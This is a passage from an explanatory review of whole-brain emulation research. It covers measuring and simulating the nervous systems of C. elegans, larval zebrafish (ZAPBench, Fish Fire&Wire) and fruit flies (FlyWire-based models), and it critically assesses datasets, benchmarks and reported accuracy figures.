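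The measurements still helped predict neural activity. Randi and colleagues summarized each connection as a kernel, a mathematical function that converts the activity of the first neuron into the expected activity of the second. A simulation built from these kernels was better than synapse counts or the wiring-based model at predicting which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. The kernels include the effects of fast extrasynaptic signals because they describe how one neuron affects another, regardless of how the signal travels.

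The wiring diagram is still useful. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes two 2025 preprints that found the connectome looks very different from the functional map but can still predict neural activity. Both findings can hold because each entry in the functional map adds up the effects of many routes. Modelers can also now test their simulations against the measured map. For example, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* compares a simulated signal map with the measured one for the neurons that control forward and backward movement, and OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* includes the atlas as validation data.

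### Predicting activity without a mechanism

Another approach is to ignore the wiring and train a general-purpose neural network on recordings. Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues, in *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, combined eight public datasets of calcium recordings from 284 worms that were moving freely, immobilized, asleep or under optogenetic stimulation. They trained networks to predict each neuron's activity at the next time step, two-thirds of a second later. They used the first half of each worm's recording for training and the second half for testing.

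The baseline was a forecast that activity would not change. A linear model's error was only 0.2 percent smaller, and among the more complex models, only the two recurrent types, which retain information about earlier activity, beat the baseline. The task was fairly easy, because the test data came from the same animals as the training data and smoothing the signals had made sudden changes rarer.

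According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the models could forecast about 20 to 30 steps ahead, or up to 20 seconds. Simeon and colleagues write that their results fall short of long-range prediction. The models also receive no information about what the worm senses or does, so if a worm meets a new smell ten seconds into the forecast, the forecast cannot account for it.

More training data did reduce the error, by a factor of about 1.57 with each doubling for the type of network that improved fastest. The rate was similar across datasets from different laboratories. Zanichelli and colleagues extrapolate that predicting 180 steps, or two minutes, would require about 30 times as much data, from roughly 8,400 worms.

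That figure is probably optimistic, because it assumes that a model with one-ninth of the error can predict nine times as far ahead. In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially, so cutting the initial error to a ninth extends the prediction by only a fixed number of seconds. The number of worms required could then be far larger, though an emulation wouldn't need to be that exact. The greater weakness of this approach is that it relies mostly on passive recordings, from which it is often impossible to tell cause from correlation.

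### The missing measurements

Most of the worm's neurons don't seem to fire the brief, all-or-none spikes that carry signals in larger brains. They respond instead with voltage changes that vary in size. A few do produce all-or-none events using calcium, but researchers don't yet have a good estimate of how often these occur in natural conditions.

Graded signals are slow, so Haspel and colleagues think a microscope could follow them at 10 to 100 frames a second, whereas following spikes would require a resolution of about a millisecond. But the voltage changes are often small and hard to distinguish from noise with current fluorescent voltage sensors. Experimenters can learn a good deal about a spiking neuron just by counting spikes, but in a graded neuron the size of the change matters, and calcium imaging measures it only indirectly.

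The table summarizes the main gaps, based on the account by Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Measurement | What researchers have | What modelers lack |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical recording | Patch-clamp data from one or a few cells at a time, in dissected and immobilized worms | Channel properties of most neurons; strength and timing of most synapses |
| Calcium imaging during movement | About 150 head neurons in some 60 worms, for 16 minutes each at 1.7 frames a second | A large dataset that covers 90 percent of all neurons at once |
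| Voltage imaging | Individual neurons in several hundred worms, for 30 to 60 seconds each | Clear signals from the whole nervous system |
| Neuropeptides | 461 matched pairs of peptide and receptor | Where and when neurons release each peptide in a living worm |

A calcium imaging study can report near-complete coverage without having recorded one worm's whole nervous system. Randi and colleagues recorded 186 of the 188 neurons in the head, but only by combining data from many worms. Combining worms works if the same neuron behaves alike in all of them, but they found that many connections varied in strength and timing between worms, and even between trials on one worm. *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns*, from Neuroscience News, describes a study that tracked nearly every neuron in the worm's brain as the worm steered toward or away from odors. A worm's "brain"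 usually means the dense cluster of neurons in its head. Many of the motor neurons that make it crawl lie farther back along the body, so a recording can cover the brain and still miss much of the nervous system.

Neuropeptides may be the largest gap. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of them and about 150 receptors. One peptide can act on several receptors and one receptor can respond to several peptides, with effects that last from seconds to hours. Matching peptides to receptors gives modelers a list of possible connections, as a connectome does, but not their strength. Such chemical signaling matters for behavior. In the odor study, the neuromodulator tyramine coordinated the sequence in which the worms detected a smell, chose an angle, reversed and turned. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that accounts for neuropeptides.

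### Proposals to measure every neuron

Haspel and colleagues propose to measure the missing values systematically. The group has more than 30 members, including the neuroscientists Edward Boyden and Konrad Körding as well as Skuhersky and many of the leading worm researchers. They want to find an input-output function for every neuron. For neuron *j*, this is a rule *f* that gives its activity *y* at time *t* from the recent activity *x* of all the cells that influence it and from its internal state *s*:

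*y*ⱼ(*t*) = *f*ⱼ(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *s*ⱼ)

Researchers could in principle simulate the worm if they had a rule for how each neuron and muscle cell responds to its inputs, plus a model of the body and its surroundings. The rules would include the effects of peptides and gap junctions without representing them separately. An engineer can similarly simulate a chip by knowing what each transistor does with its inputs.

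Collecting enough data is the difficult part. Haspel and colleagues suggest engineering worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being light-sensitive. A flash would then activate two neurons on average, in a different combination in each worm. Tiny fluid channels would carry the worms to the microscope ten at a time, and software would identify the neurons from their colored labels. One setup could process about 50,000 worms a year, which the team considers enough to test the effect of all roughly 90,000 pairwise stimulations. There are about 4.5 million combinations of three neurons, so the plan depends on fitting functions that predict responses to untested combinations.

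A simulation of a simple linear network of 100 neurons tested which kind of data helps most in recovering the network's connections. Longer recordings improved the predictions somewhat, but adding artificial perturbations improved them much more. This supports the emphasis on stimulation, although real worm neurons are not linear and their connections would be harder to recover.

Haspel and colleagues estimate that the real worm would require about 900,000 seconds of recording, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 animals. That is 250 hours, not the 250 days they state. Randi and colleagues' recordings total at most 75 hours, so by this estimate the field would need only a little over three times as much, though from the whole body and with several neurons stimulated together. That increase is probably too small, and elsewhere in the same paper Haspel and colleagues mention many thousands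 of hours. Even that seems feasible for a well-funded team with automated equipment.

The target set by Haspel and colleagues includes crawling, feeding, egg laying, defecation and mating. It leaves out learning, because experiments on learning take longer than the few-minute recordings they can collect in bulk. They would judge the result by comparing perhaps 1,000 simulated worms, each with slightly different settings, with a group of real ones. The simulated worms should react to stimulation in the same ways as the real worms and vary as much. A successful model would pass the perturbation test and most of the behavioral ones, but it couldn't show what a trained worm remembers.

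Existing datasets on the worm's activity, wiring and molecules come from different animals, which makes them hard to relate to one another. As a further step, Boyden and Körding (2025) propose in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* to stimulate and record a worm, then preserve it and map its connections and molecules with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve finer detail. With both kinds of data from the same animals, researchers could look for rules that predict how a neuron behaves from the molecules it contains. They would test the rules by, for example, removing an ion channel from both the model and a real worm and comparing the effects.

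Skuhersky's own plan, described in Asterisk, relies more on activity recordings. He would image the nervous systems of thousands of worms during many behaviors and apply symbolic regression, a machine learning method that searches for formulas that explain data. The formulas should yield each neuron's electrical properties and the strength of each connection. He expects them to look like the equations researchers already derive from patch-clamp experiments. He would consider a simulation good if it responds to a poke or a flash of light as a real worm would and doesn't drift further from real behavior over time.

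Activity recordings alone probably cannot determine these values. Haspel and colleagues write that estimating the interactions between neurons from behavior or ongoing activity is "essentially impossible", because many different sets of properties produce the same result. Skuhersky co-wrote the paper, so he presumably sees perturbation as part of the work, even though his essay puts less weight on it. Symbolic regression does have the advantage of producing equations that people can inspect and compare with electrical recordings.

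None of these plans has yet become a large project. Stephen Larson, who has led OpenWorm since its early days, called in 2021 for an "Allen Institute for *C. elegans* research" that would bring the necessary specialists together. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the worm has no focused research organization, an independent team built for projects that need many kinds of expertise. In May 2026 John White gave OpenWorm his share of that year's Wiley Prize in Biomedical Sciences. Larson (2026) reports in *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm* that this was the largest single gift in the project's history. It will pay for newer connectome data in the project's online worm browser and for student travel, which are useful but won't produce the missing recordings.

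The worm still has advocates. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Boyden's laboratory, calls it the most scientifically grounded and promising route to whole brain emulation. Whether he is right depends on how much of what works in the worm would also work in other animals.

### What a worm emulation would show

If the plan of Haspel and colleagues worked, a simulation built from input-output functions would match real worms across their behaviors and under new perturbations. This would show that measuring how each neuron responds to its inputs is enough to reproduce how at least one nervous system works, without modeling every molecule. It would be the first direct evidence that brains have a level below which further detail can be left out, as emulation requires. A failure with good data could also be informative.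 For example, it might show that one function per neuron is too coarse, since signals can differ between parts of a single worm neuron.

The result might not transfer directly to animals whose neurons mostly spike. Randi and colleagues suggest that signaling by diffusion may be especially well suited to an animal as small as the worm, so peptides could matter less in larger animals. Activity in a larger brain might therefore follow its wiring more closely, which would make that part of emulation easier than in the worm.

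Working out each neuron's input-output function by stimulation would not carry over to a human brain. A human cortical neuron has on the order of 10,000 inputs, and Haspel and colleagues consider the method infeasible for such a neuron. They hope researchers can learn from the worm how to predict these functions from a connectome annotated with molecular information. A worm emulation would therefore be much more valuable for emulating larger brains if it came with a reliable way to predict function from structure than if it relied entirely on measurements of each neuron.

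Neither kind would show whether scanning can be done at a much larger scale. White's group traced the worm's neurons by hand, with colored pens on printed micrographs, over about 15 years. Imaging a whole worm at a resolution of 10 nanometers would produce 4 to 12 terabytes of data, which fits on a few hard drives. A mouse brain at the same resolution would produce around 900,000 terabytes. Even complete success with the worm would not show that anyone could collect that much data or correct the errors made in tracing neurons through it.

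## Recording and mapping the same brain in larval zebrafish

Researchers have recorded the activity of many worms and mapped the wiring of several others, but they do not yet have both from the same worm. In a larval zebrafish, a team from Harvard, Google and Janelia recorded the activity of most of the brain's neurons for about two hours, then sliced the brain and imaged it finely enough to see its synapses. Chen (2026), in *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain*, recalls that in 1979 Francis Crick gave almost exactly this combination as an example of something it was no use asking for. Crick was referring to a cubic millimeter of tissue, and the larva's whole brain is about a twelfth of that volume.

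The larva is also more like a mammal than the worm is, because it is a vertebrate and its neurons signal with spikes. By about its fourth day it can swim, dart away from danger and make the turns it uses to hunt. Zanichelli and colleagues note that it breathes through its skin until about day 15, so experimenters can hold it still in gel for hours without anesthetic. They have to work early, because the skin of ordinary larvae darkens within a week or two and the brain grows from roughly 100,000 neurons to about 10 million in the adult.

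### Filming a whole brain

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer et al., 2025) describes one such recording in detail. The larva was six days old and genetically modified so that its neurons produced a fluorescent calcium indicator in their nuclei. The experimenters paralyzed it with a toxin that blocks signals from nerves to muscles, but it could still try to swim, and fine pipettes on its tail picked up the signals in its motor nerves. A projector showed moving stripes beneath it. In some of the tests, the stripes slid backward whenever the fish tried to swim, as a riverbed would appear to do if the fish were moving forward.

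Two lasers, one from the left and one from the front, each swept out a thin sheet of light that lit a single horizontal slice of the brain. The side laser switched off as it passed the eyes so it didn't stimulate the retina. A camera above photographed the glowing slice, then the optics moved up four thousandths of a millimeter for the next one. Seventy-two slices made up one three-dimensional image of the brain. The microscope produced an image every 0.914 seconds, 7,879 in all.

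The brain shifted and changed shape during those two hours, so software warped every image to fit a reference. A neural network, trained on about 2,000 neurons that people had outlined by hand, then located the cell bodies. This produced 71,721 activity traces, each showing the average brightness of one neuron's cell body over time.

Even the best zebrafish recordings miss about a fifth of the brain. Most of what this recording misses is on the underside, where the microscope could not see clearly. Its traces amount to 72 percent of the neurons if the brain has 100,000, but only 51 percent if it has about 140,000, as Janelia counted. Janelia's count is probably more accurate because it comes from electron microscopy of what appears to be the same fish. Both percentages are well below even the 90 percent threshold for a whole brain in the September 2025 version of the report by Zanichelli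 and colleagues.

The slow signal is a greater limitation. A Purkinje cell in the larva's cerebellum fires about nine simple spikes a second, so one image blurs eight of them together. Motor neurons in zebrafish embryos reach 40 to 50 spikes a second during bursts. If one neuron makes another fire a few milliseconds later, both brighten in the same image, so the image doesn't show which fired first. The top and bottom slices of each image are also recorded nearly a second apart. Calcium changes even more slowly in the nucleus than in the rest of the cell. Lueckmann and colleagues advise treating the data as a smoothed version of the brain's electrical activity.

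Voltage imaging would solve the timing problem because its indicators respond directly to the electrical signal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recent demonstrations in larval zebrafish come close to recording tens of thousands of neurons fast enough to follow spikes. These recordings are short, and nobody has yet captured every spike in any animal's brain. A microscope that imaged the brain 200 times per second would have about 0.5% of the time the Janelia microscope had to collect light for each image. Stronger lasers could make up some of the difference, but light damages living tissue. For now, researchers can record most of the brain slowly for hours or a smaller part of it quickly for a short time.

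### Forecasting the activity

ZAPBench is a benchmark built on this recording. A model receives the activity of every recorded neuron over either 4 time steps (under 4 seconds) or 256 (about 4 minutes) and predicts the next 32 (about half a minute). It may also use what the fish was seeing. The fish went through nine conditions, including drifting stripes, flashes of light and darkness, and 15 minutes in which swimming had no effect on what it saw. Lueckmann and colleagues split eight of them by time, with 70 percent for training, 10 percent for choosing between models and 20 percent for testing. They used the ninth, which lit the two sides of the fish's view in different combinations, only for testing. The score is the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between predicted and measured brightness as a fraction of the neuron's baseline.

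Two simple forecasts serve as baselines. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The other predicts the neuron's average response at the same point in other repeats of the stimulus. Most models beat the first, but the second was harder to beat. With 4 steps of context, only 53 of 120 model runs beat it when predicting half a minute ahead. Much of what can be predicted that far ahead may be the fish's regular response to a repeating stimulus.

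*Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the best of the original models with short context. It worked directly on the three-dimensional video, which preserves neuron positions that the separate traces lose. With four minutes of context, its advantage nearly vanished, and a simple model that treated every neuron in isolation did about as well. Training the video model first on recordings from other larvae, with ten times as much data, did not improve its forecasts.

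AI-written programs have since done better. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote forecasting programs, scored them and revised the most promising ones. One program beat every earlier model except at predicting a single step ahead, and a second program, tuned for that task, beat them at it. Each trained in under two hours on one modest graphics chip, whereas the video model needed 36 hours on 16 much more powerful ones. *Aster* (Bicker, 2026) gives the one-step errors as 0.0182 for the video model and 0.0176 for the best AI-written program, about 3 percent lower.

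Aygün and colleagues also asked for a more biological program. The resulting program simulated each neuron's ion channels separately and used a learned correction in place of synapses. It was competitive with the simpler trace-based models but did not beat the video model, so adding biological detail does not automatically improve forecasts.

Scores from other datasets are hard to compare with these. For example, *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports a next-step error below 0.02, but its model predicts estimated spike probabilities instead of brightness.

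An error of 0.0176 is hard to judge because Lueckmann and colleagues don't know the lowest error a model could reach. Some of the brain's activity is random, and some depends on things that nobody recorded, such as smells, touch and neuromodulators, so even a perfect model would make some error. If the minimum is 0.017, the one-step problem is nearly solved, but if it is 0.010, models could still improve a lot.

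A good score is also weak evidence that a model has the right mechanism. One model that ignores every connection between neurons, and so can't explain how a brain works, nearly matched the best model when it had four minutes of context. An accurate emulation might even score worse than a statistical forecast, because its random fluctuations would not line up with the fish's. If the noise followed a bell curve, a single run of a perfect emulation would have an error about 41 percent larger than a forecast that always predicted the average. Averaging many runs would remove this disadvantage. It would also help to measure whether predicted activity has realistic statistics, as Lueckmann and colleagues suggest.

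### The wiring of the same fish

After the recording, the team imaged the larva's brain with an electron microscope at a resolution of 4 by 4 by 30 nanometers. The three institutions opened the Fish Fire&Wire dataset to outside researchers in 2026. It appears to come from the ZAPBench fish, since the fish's age, the teams and the behavioral tests match. According to Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* page, the team has aligned the activity to the wiring cell by cell. The dataset also includes glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells), blood vessels, sense organs and the nerves' outputs to muscle, so researchers can trace a path from sensation to movement.

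The two datasets must be aligned precisely, because an error can assign a neuron its neighbor's activity. In 2025, Lueckmann and colleagues had matched about 45,000 cells to within 0.01 millimeters, but that distance is wider than many of the larva's cell bodies. Chen reports that the team can now look up both activity and connections for most of the brain's neurons.

The connectome covers the whole brain, but it is a draft that still contains uncorrected errors. Janelia introduces it as the first whole-brain connectome of a vertebrate, and *Recurrent Networks Across Inter- and Intra- Regions*, a 2026 conference abstract from Harvard, describes synapse-level annotation across the entire nervous system. But Janelia also calls the work "not yet complete", and annotators are still proofreading it. In September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) called the released data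 preliminary and the fully proofread zebrafish map "upcoming".

Fish1, a dataset from a different larva, seven days old, adds to the confusion. Harvard University describes it as a comprehensive whole-brain resource, but it is also still open to proofreading. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* reports about 30 million synapses in Fish1. The dataset also has molecular labels that distinguish many excitatory neurons from inhibitory ones, while Janelia lists no such labels for Fish Fire&Wire. Modelers who use Fish Fire&Wire may have to use a neuron's shape, its activity or similar cells in Fish1 to infer whether it is excitatory or inhibitory.

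Not counting students, Fish Fire&Wire lists 25 people under annotation, proofreading and project support. If all of them proofread full time, the 35 person-years of work that Janelia expects would take about 17 months. Laboratories can request numbered snapshots of the draft if they agree to wait until December 1, 2027 to submit papers or preprints that use them. Forecasters should therefore give little weight to a lack of published models from this fish before 2028.

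### Circuit models and a virtual fish

Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) have already used a wiring map of part of one larva's brainstem to successfully model the circuit that holds the eyes in position. The brain moves the eyes left by sending their muscles a brief burst of spikes, but it needs a steady signal to keep them there. The circuit, called an integrator, produces that signal by adding up the bursts over time.

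The model is linear, so each neuron responds in proportion to the weighted sum of its inputs. A standard equation for such a circuit is

τ d*r*/d*t* = −*r* + *Wr* + *b*

where *r* lists the firing rates, *W* holds the connection strengths, *b* is the input from outside and τ is the time a lone neuron's activity takes to fade. Suppose the connections feed a fraction λ of some pattern of activity back into the same pattern. The pattern then fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − λ). If τ is 0.1 seconds and λ is 0.99, it lasts about 10 seconds. If λ is 0.98 it lasts only 5, and if λ is 1.01 the activity grows without limit.

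Nobody can read connection strengths from electron micrographs to within 1 percent, so a modeler has to tune the overall scale of the strengths until the circuit holds its signal. Because of this tuning, the signal's persistence is a weak test of the model. A better test is whether the model predicts which neurons carry the signal and how strongly, because this depends on the pattern of wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model's dynamics agreed well with calcium imaging from 20 other larvae.

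Because the wiring and the recordings came from different fish, this comparison could only be between populations of neurons and couldn't show whether the model was right about a particular cell. Worm researchers can partly avoid this problem by finding the same named neuron in another worm, but zebrafish brains vary more, and most of their neurons have no exact counterpart in another fish. This is the main reason to record and map the same individual. *Correlative light and electron microscopy reveals the fine circuit structure* describes a smaller dataset that does this for the anterior hindbrain, where larvae accumulate visual evidence before acting. Neurons of particular shapes had characteristic activity patterns and different roles in the computation, so a neuron's shape is a clue to its function, at least in this region.

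Other models include the fish's body. In 2025, a group that includes Eva Naumann at Duke University published simZFish, a simulation of the optomotor response, the reflex by which a fish follows a moving scene and so avoids drifting downstream. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) describes how it works. The body is 4 millimeters long, has motorized joints and moves through simulated water. Two cameras act as eyes, and their view changes with each movement. A simulated retina detects motion in four directions, and the pretectum, a visual area, combines the signals from both eyes. One group of command neurons then controls how vigorously the fish swims, and another controls which way it turns.

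The virtual fish responds to moving stripes with the mix of swims and turns that real larvae make. Its designers based the circuit on earlier anatomical and physiological findings rather than a complete connectome, and it covers only one reflex. It therefore passes the one-behavior test but is far from a minimal brain emulation.

### Testing a model against a known mechanism

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski then used simZFish to test methods for discovering how a brain works. Every connection in simZFish is in the code, so they could check whether a model had found the full mechanism, which is impossible in a real fish because nobody knows it. The researchers recorded 36 units while the virtual fish watched four patterns of motion, and had a language model write and refine programs that predicted the activity. They let the programs learn from three of the patterns and tested them on the fourth.

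The best program's error on the familiar patterns was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting models, but it did much worse on the fourth pattern. The program also relied on connections that don't exist. It predicted the activity of neurons in the later stage of the pretectum largely from one another's past activity, but these neurons get their input from the earlier stage.

The researchers repeated the search with hints from the wiring diagram, which showed what connections existed but not their strength or whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The best program now did well on the unfamiliar pattern. It also identified which connections between the two stages were excitatory and which were inhibitory, and their relative strengths. By the researchers' measure, the error in its effective connections was more than 30 times smaller than before.

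In another experiment, they removed the true circuit's visual input and had it forecast from past activity alone. It did worse than a naive forecast of no change, because its activity died away without input. If a benchmark for models of real fish leaves out important sensory signals, it could therefore rank the correct mechanism below a wrong one. ZAPBench includes the visual stimulus but not smell, touch or sound. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski propose using the connectome to identify sensory neurons, then giving models those neurons' activity as an input.

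This is good evidence that wiring can help recover a mechanism, but simZFish is an easy case. The circuit is tiny, and the researchers could observe all the relevant activity without noise, a thousand times a second. They also used the order of the processing stages and the role of each input as hints. In the real fish, the recording is about 900 times slower and misses many neurons, and the wiring diagram still contains errors.

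### What a zebrafish emulation would show

The most valuable result would be a rule for inferring what neurons do from their structure. Researchers could develop one on Fish Fire&Wire by relating the wiring and shape of some neurons to their activity, then predicting the activity of neurons they had left out. This would be a fairly weak test, because neurons in the same brain share inputs and any quirks of the recording affect them all. A stronger test would be to build a model from a second fish's map alone, and only then compare it with that fish's recorded activity. Lueckmann and colleagues imaged only one larva both ways because processing the electron microscope data is costly and laborious.

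Perturbation experiments would still be needed. The team varied what the fish saw but did not switch chosen neurons on or off, so the recording alone can't settle many questions about causation. Researchers could run those experiments on other larvae, but they would again have to match neurons between animals.

The recording could also help show how much detail an emulation needs. A larva eventually gives up and stops swimming for a while when its swimming has no effect on what it sees. Mu and colleagues found in 2019 that glia help produce this response by keeping track of failed attempts. A model made only of neurons might reproduce the fish's reflexes and still never give up. If adding glia made the model give up as the fish does, modelers would have evidence that they can't leave these cells out.

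If a structure-to-function rule worked in a second fish, researchers would have reason to try it in a mouse, whose brain is too large and opaque for them to record every neuron. If the rule failed, modelers couldn't blame differences between individuals, because the activity and wiring come from the same brain. Once proofreading had removed most of the tracing errors, the likely causes would be missing molecular data, signals outside the synapses or equations of the wrong form.

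Even a rule that works in larval zebrafish might need recalibrating for mammals, because the fish have no layered cerebral cortex and lack many mammalian cell types. A six-day-old fish has also had little time to form memories. Emulating one could show that modelers can predict a vertebrate's moment-to-moment brain activity from its wiring, but it would be poor evidence that a scan can recover years of memories.

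## Whole-brain models of the fruit fly that predict behavior

Researchers have a finished wiring diagram of the adult fruit fly's whole brain, but not yet of the larval zebrafish's. Nobody recorded activity in the mapped fly brain before slicing it, so modelers have to get the neurons' properties another way. Of two models published in 2024, one gave every neuron in the brain the same simple properties. The other covered only part of the visual system and trained the unknown properties until the network could detect motion. Experiments in living flies confirmed predictions from both models, but problems have since emerged with each.

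### From images to a signed network

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented the FlyWire connectome of one adult female fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A large community corrected the software's tracing and labeled the cells (*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, 2026).

The map's synapse counts don't show whether a connection excites or inhibits. That depends largely on which chemical the neuron releases. *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* (Eckstein, Bates and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to predict the chemical from the look of each synapse. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) used these predictions to classify each neuron,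 treating the whole neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output sites were predicted to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise.

About 55 percent of the fly's neurons appear to release acetylcholine, the usual excitatory transmitter. Another 24 percent appear to release glutamate, 14 percent GABA, and the remaining 7 percent dopamine, serotonin or octopamine. The model counts these last three as excitatory too, which is crude because they often act as modulators. Glutamate could cause larger errors because it can excite or inhibit in flies, and nobody can yet tell which it does at each connection across the brain.

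### One equation for every neuron

Shiu and colleagues used an early release of FlyWire with 127,400 proofread neurons, about 91 percent of the final number. Every one of them is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit that obeys the same two equations:

*T* d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* − *V*₀)

τ d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage and *V*₀ is its resting value, −52 millivolts (mV). The variable *g* is the input that has recently arrived through synapses. It fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, while the voltage follows more slowly, with a time constant *T* of 20 milliseconds. If the voltage passes −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV and ignores all input for 2.2 milliseconds. Its spike reaches other neurons 1.8 milliseconds later and changes each one's *g* by

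*w* = ± *n* × 0.275 mV

where *n* is the number of synapses between the two neurons and the sign comes from the predicted transmitter.

Suppose neuron A has 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron B. One spike from A adds 27.5 mV to B's *g*. Because *g* decays before the voltage can fully respond, B's voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV, peaking 9 milliseconds after the input arrives. B needs a rise of 7 mV to fire, which would take about 162 synapses with a single spike. But if A fires twice, 10 milliseconds apart, the two effects overlap and B fires about 3 milliseconds after the second input arrives. With a gap of 20 milliseconds, the voltage peaks at about 6.5 mV, just short of the threshold. Even with the 10-millisecond gap, B does not fire if an inhibitory neuron with 50 synapses onto it fires at the same moment as A's second spike.

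Almost all of these values came from earlier fly models and recordings. Shiu and colleagues chose the one free parameter, 0.275 mV per synapse, so that making the sugar-sensing neurons fire at 100 hertz (Hz, spikes per second) would drive a feeding motor neuron called MN9 at roughly 80 percent of its maximum rate. The model's basic response to sugar is therefore partly built in, and the informative tests concern which other neurons take part.

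### Tests on feeding and grooming

The team picked feeding because the whole pathway, from taste neurons to motor neurons, lies inside the mapped brain. FlyWire stops at the neck, so it leaves out the neurons that control walking.

In a typical simulated experiment, the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, at rates from 10 to 200 Hz. Activity spread to 45 neurons at the lowest rate and 455 at the highest. One of them was MN9, which lifts the proboscis's largest segment. The MN9 on the side away from the sugar fired more strongly, which fits the way flies bend the proboscis toward food. The researchers then activated or silenced the 200 most active neurons one at a time. The model predicted that 47 neurons responded to sugar and could trigger feeding, and that silencing any one of 14 of these neurons would weaken the response.

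The largest test of the model in live flies was a screen of 106 cell types in the brain's feeding region. The researchers bred flies in which light activated one cell type, then watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted that 11 of the types would lift it, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would not, 4 did.

The most impressive prediction concerned Ir94e taste neurons, which researchers had thought might attract flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9. When the team activated them in real flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often in response to a weak sugar solution. The model also correctly predicted that strong sugar would overcome inhibition from Ir94e neurons but not from bitter-sensing ones.

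The team also tried the model on antennal grooming, using neurons that sense movement of the antennae. Two groups of these cells, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to a grooming neuron called aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The simulation predicted that only JO-CE would strongly activate aBN1, which isn't obvious from the synapse counts alone, and calcium imaging confirmed the prediction. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the signal from JO-F, though the team hadn't yet tested that explanation in flies.

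### Where 91 and 95 percent come from

Shiu and colleagues report that 91 percent of 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments. Most of the predictions were yes-or-no, such as whether a cell type responds to sugar or whether activating it lifts the proboscis. The table shows some of the results.

| Question | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Do ten cell types known to respond to sugar respond in the model? | 10 of 10 |
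| Can each of those ten types activate MN9? | 8 of 10 |
| Does silencing the five types known to be needed for sugar feeding reduce MN9's firing by more than 20 percent? | 3 of 5 |
| Does activating a cell type lift the proboscis? | 101 of 106 |
| Do six neurons predicted to be needed for the response to water prove necessary? | 5 of 6 |
| Do five neurons predicted to be unnecessary for it prove unnecessary? | 4 of 5 |

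The 95 percent figure appears in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, a repost of an announcement by the company Eon Systems, which says the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The paper gives no overall accuracy figure. The 95 percent probably comes from the screen, since 101 of 106 is 95 percent. In the paper's robustness checks, 95 percent is how often two versions of the model agreed with each other.

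It is also easy to score well on the screen, because most cell types had no effect. Only 14 of the 106 lifted the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 percent. The model found 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm, which is more informative than its overall score on the screen. Excluding the screen, the paper reports an accuracy of 84 percent. That is probably the better summary, although it covers only two circuits that researchers already understood fairly well.

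The results don't depend much on the exact value of the free parameter. Raising or lowering it by 30 percent, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, reduced accuracy from 91 percent to 88 or 85 percent. The results depend more on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When the team made glutamate excitatory, bitter taste and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding, and the false positive rate in the screen rose from 1 to 16 percent.

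### Training the unknown values

Lappalainen and colleagues kept the wiring fixed and used training to find the values that the wiring doesn't specify. Their model covers the motion pathways of the right eye, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types arranged in 721 repeating columns. They assembled it from detailed maps of parts of the optic lobe, the fly's visual center. Each cell type has its own resting voltage and time constant, and each kind of connection has its own strength per synapse. The model therefore has 734 unknown values, compared with one in the model by Shiu and colleagues and well over a million if the wiring were unknown too.

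To find these values, Lappalainen and colleagues fed the network film clips and trained it to estimate how each part of the image was moving. A second, smaller network decoded this estimate from the fly network's activity at a single instant, so the fly network itself had to compare past and present images.

Training used no recordings of neurons, so 26 published studies of the fly's visual system could serve as a test. Experiments had already shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or darker. The median prediction across the trained models was right for all 32, and the model that was best at the task was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the fly's known motion detectors, have a preferred direction of motion and that their main input neurons do not. In one of the clearer mistakes, the best models predicted the wrong sign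 for the response of cell type Tm4 to a brief flash.

Training explains only part of the score of 32 out of 32. Models with the real wiring and random values for everything else also predicted preferences for light or dark well, presumably because these depend mostly on how many inhibitory steps a signal passes through. But they predicted direction poorly. Trained models given only which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring between cells, were poor at predicting activity in general. Predicting direction well required both the detailed wiring and the training.

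Lappalainen and colleagues think the method works because brains are sparsely connected, which leaves fewer ways for a network to do a task. They tested this on artificial networks that read handwritten digits. A second network trained with the same connections reproduced the first one's activity with a median correlation of 0.85 when only 10 percent of possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80 percent did. This is encouraging for larger animals, whose brains are also sparsely connected.

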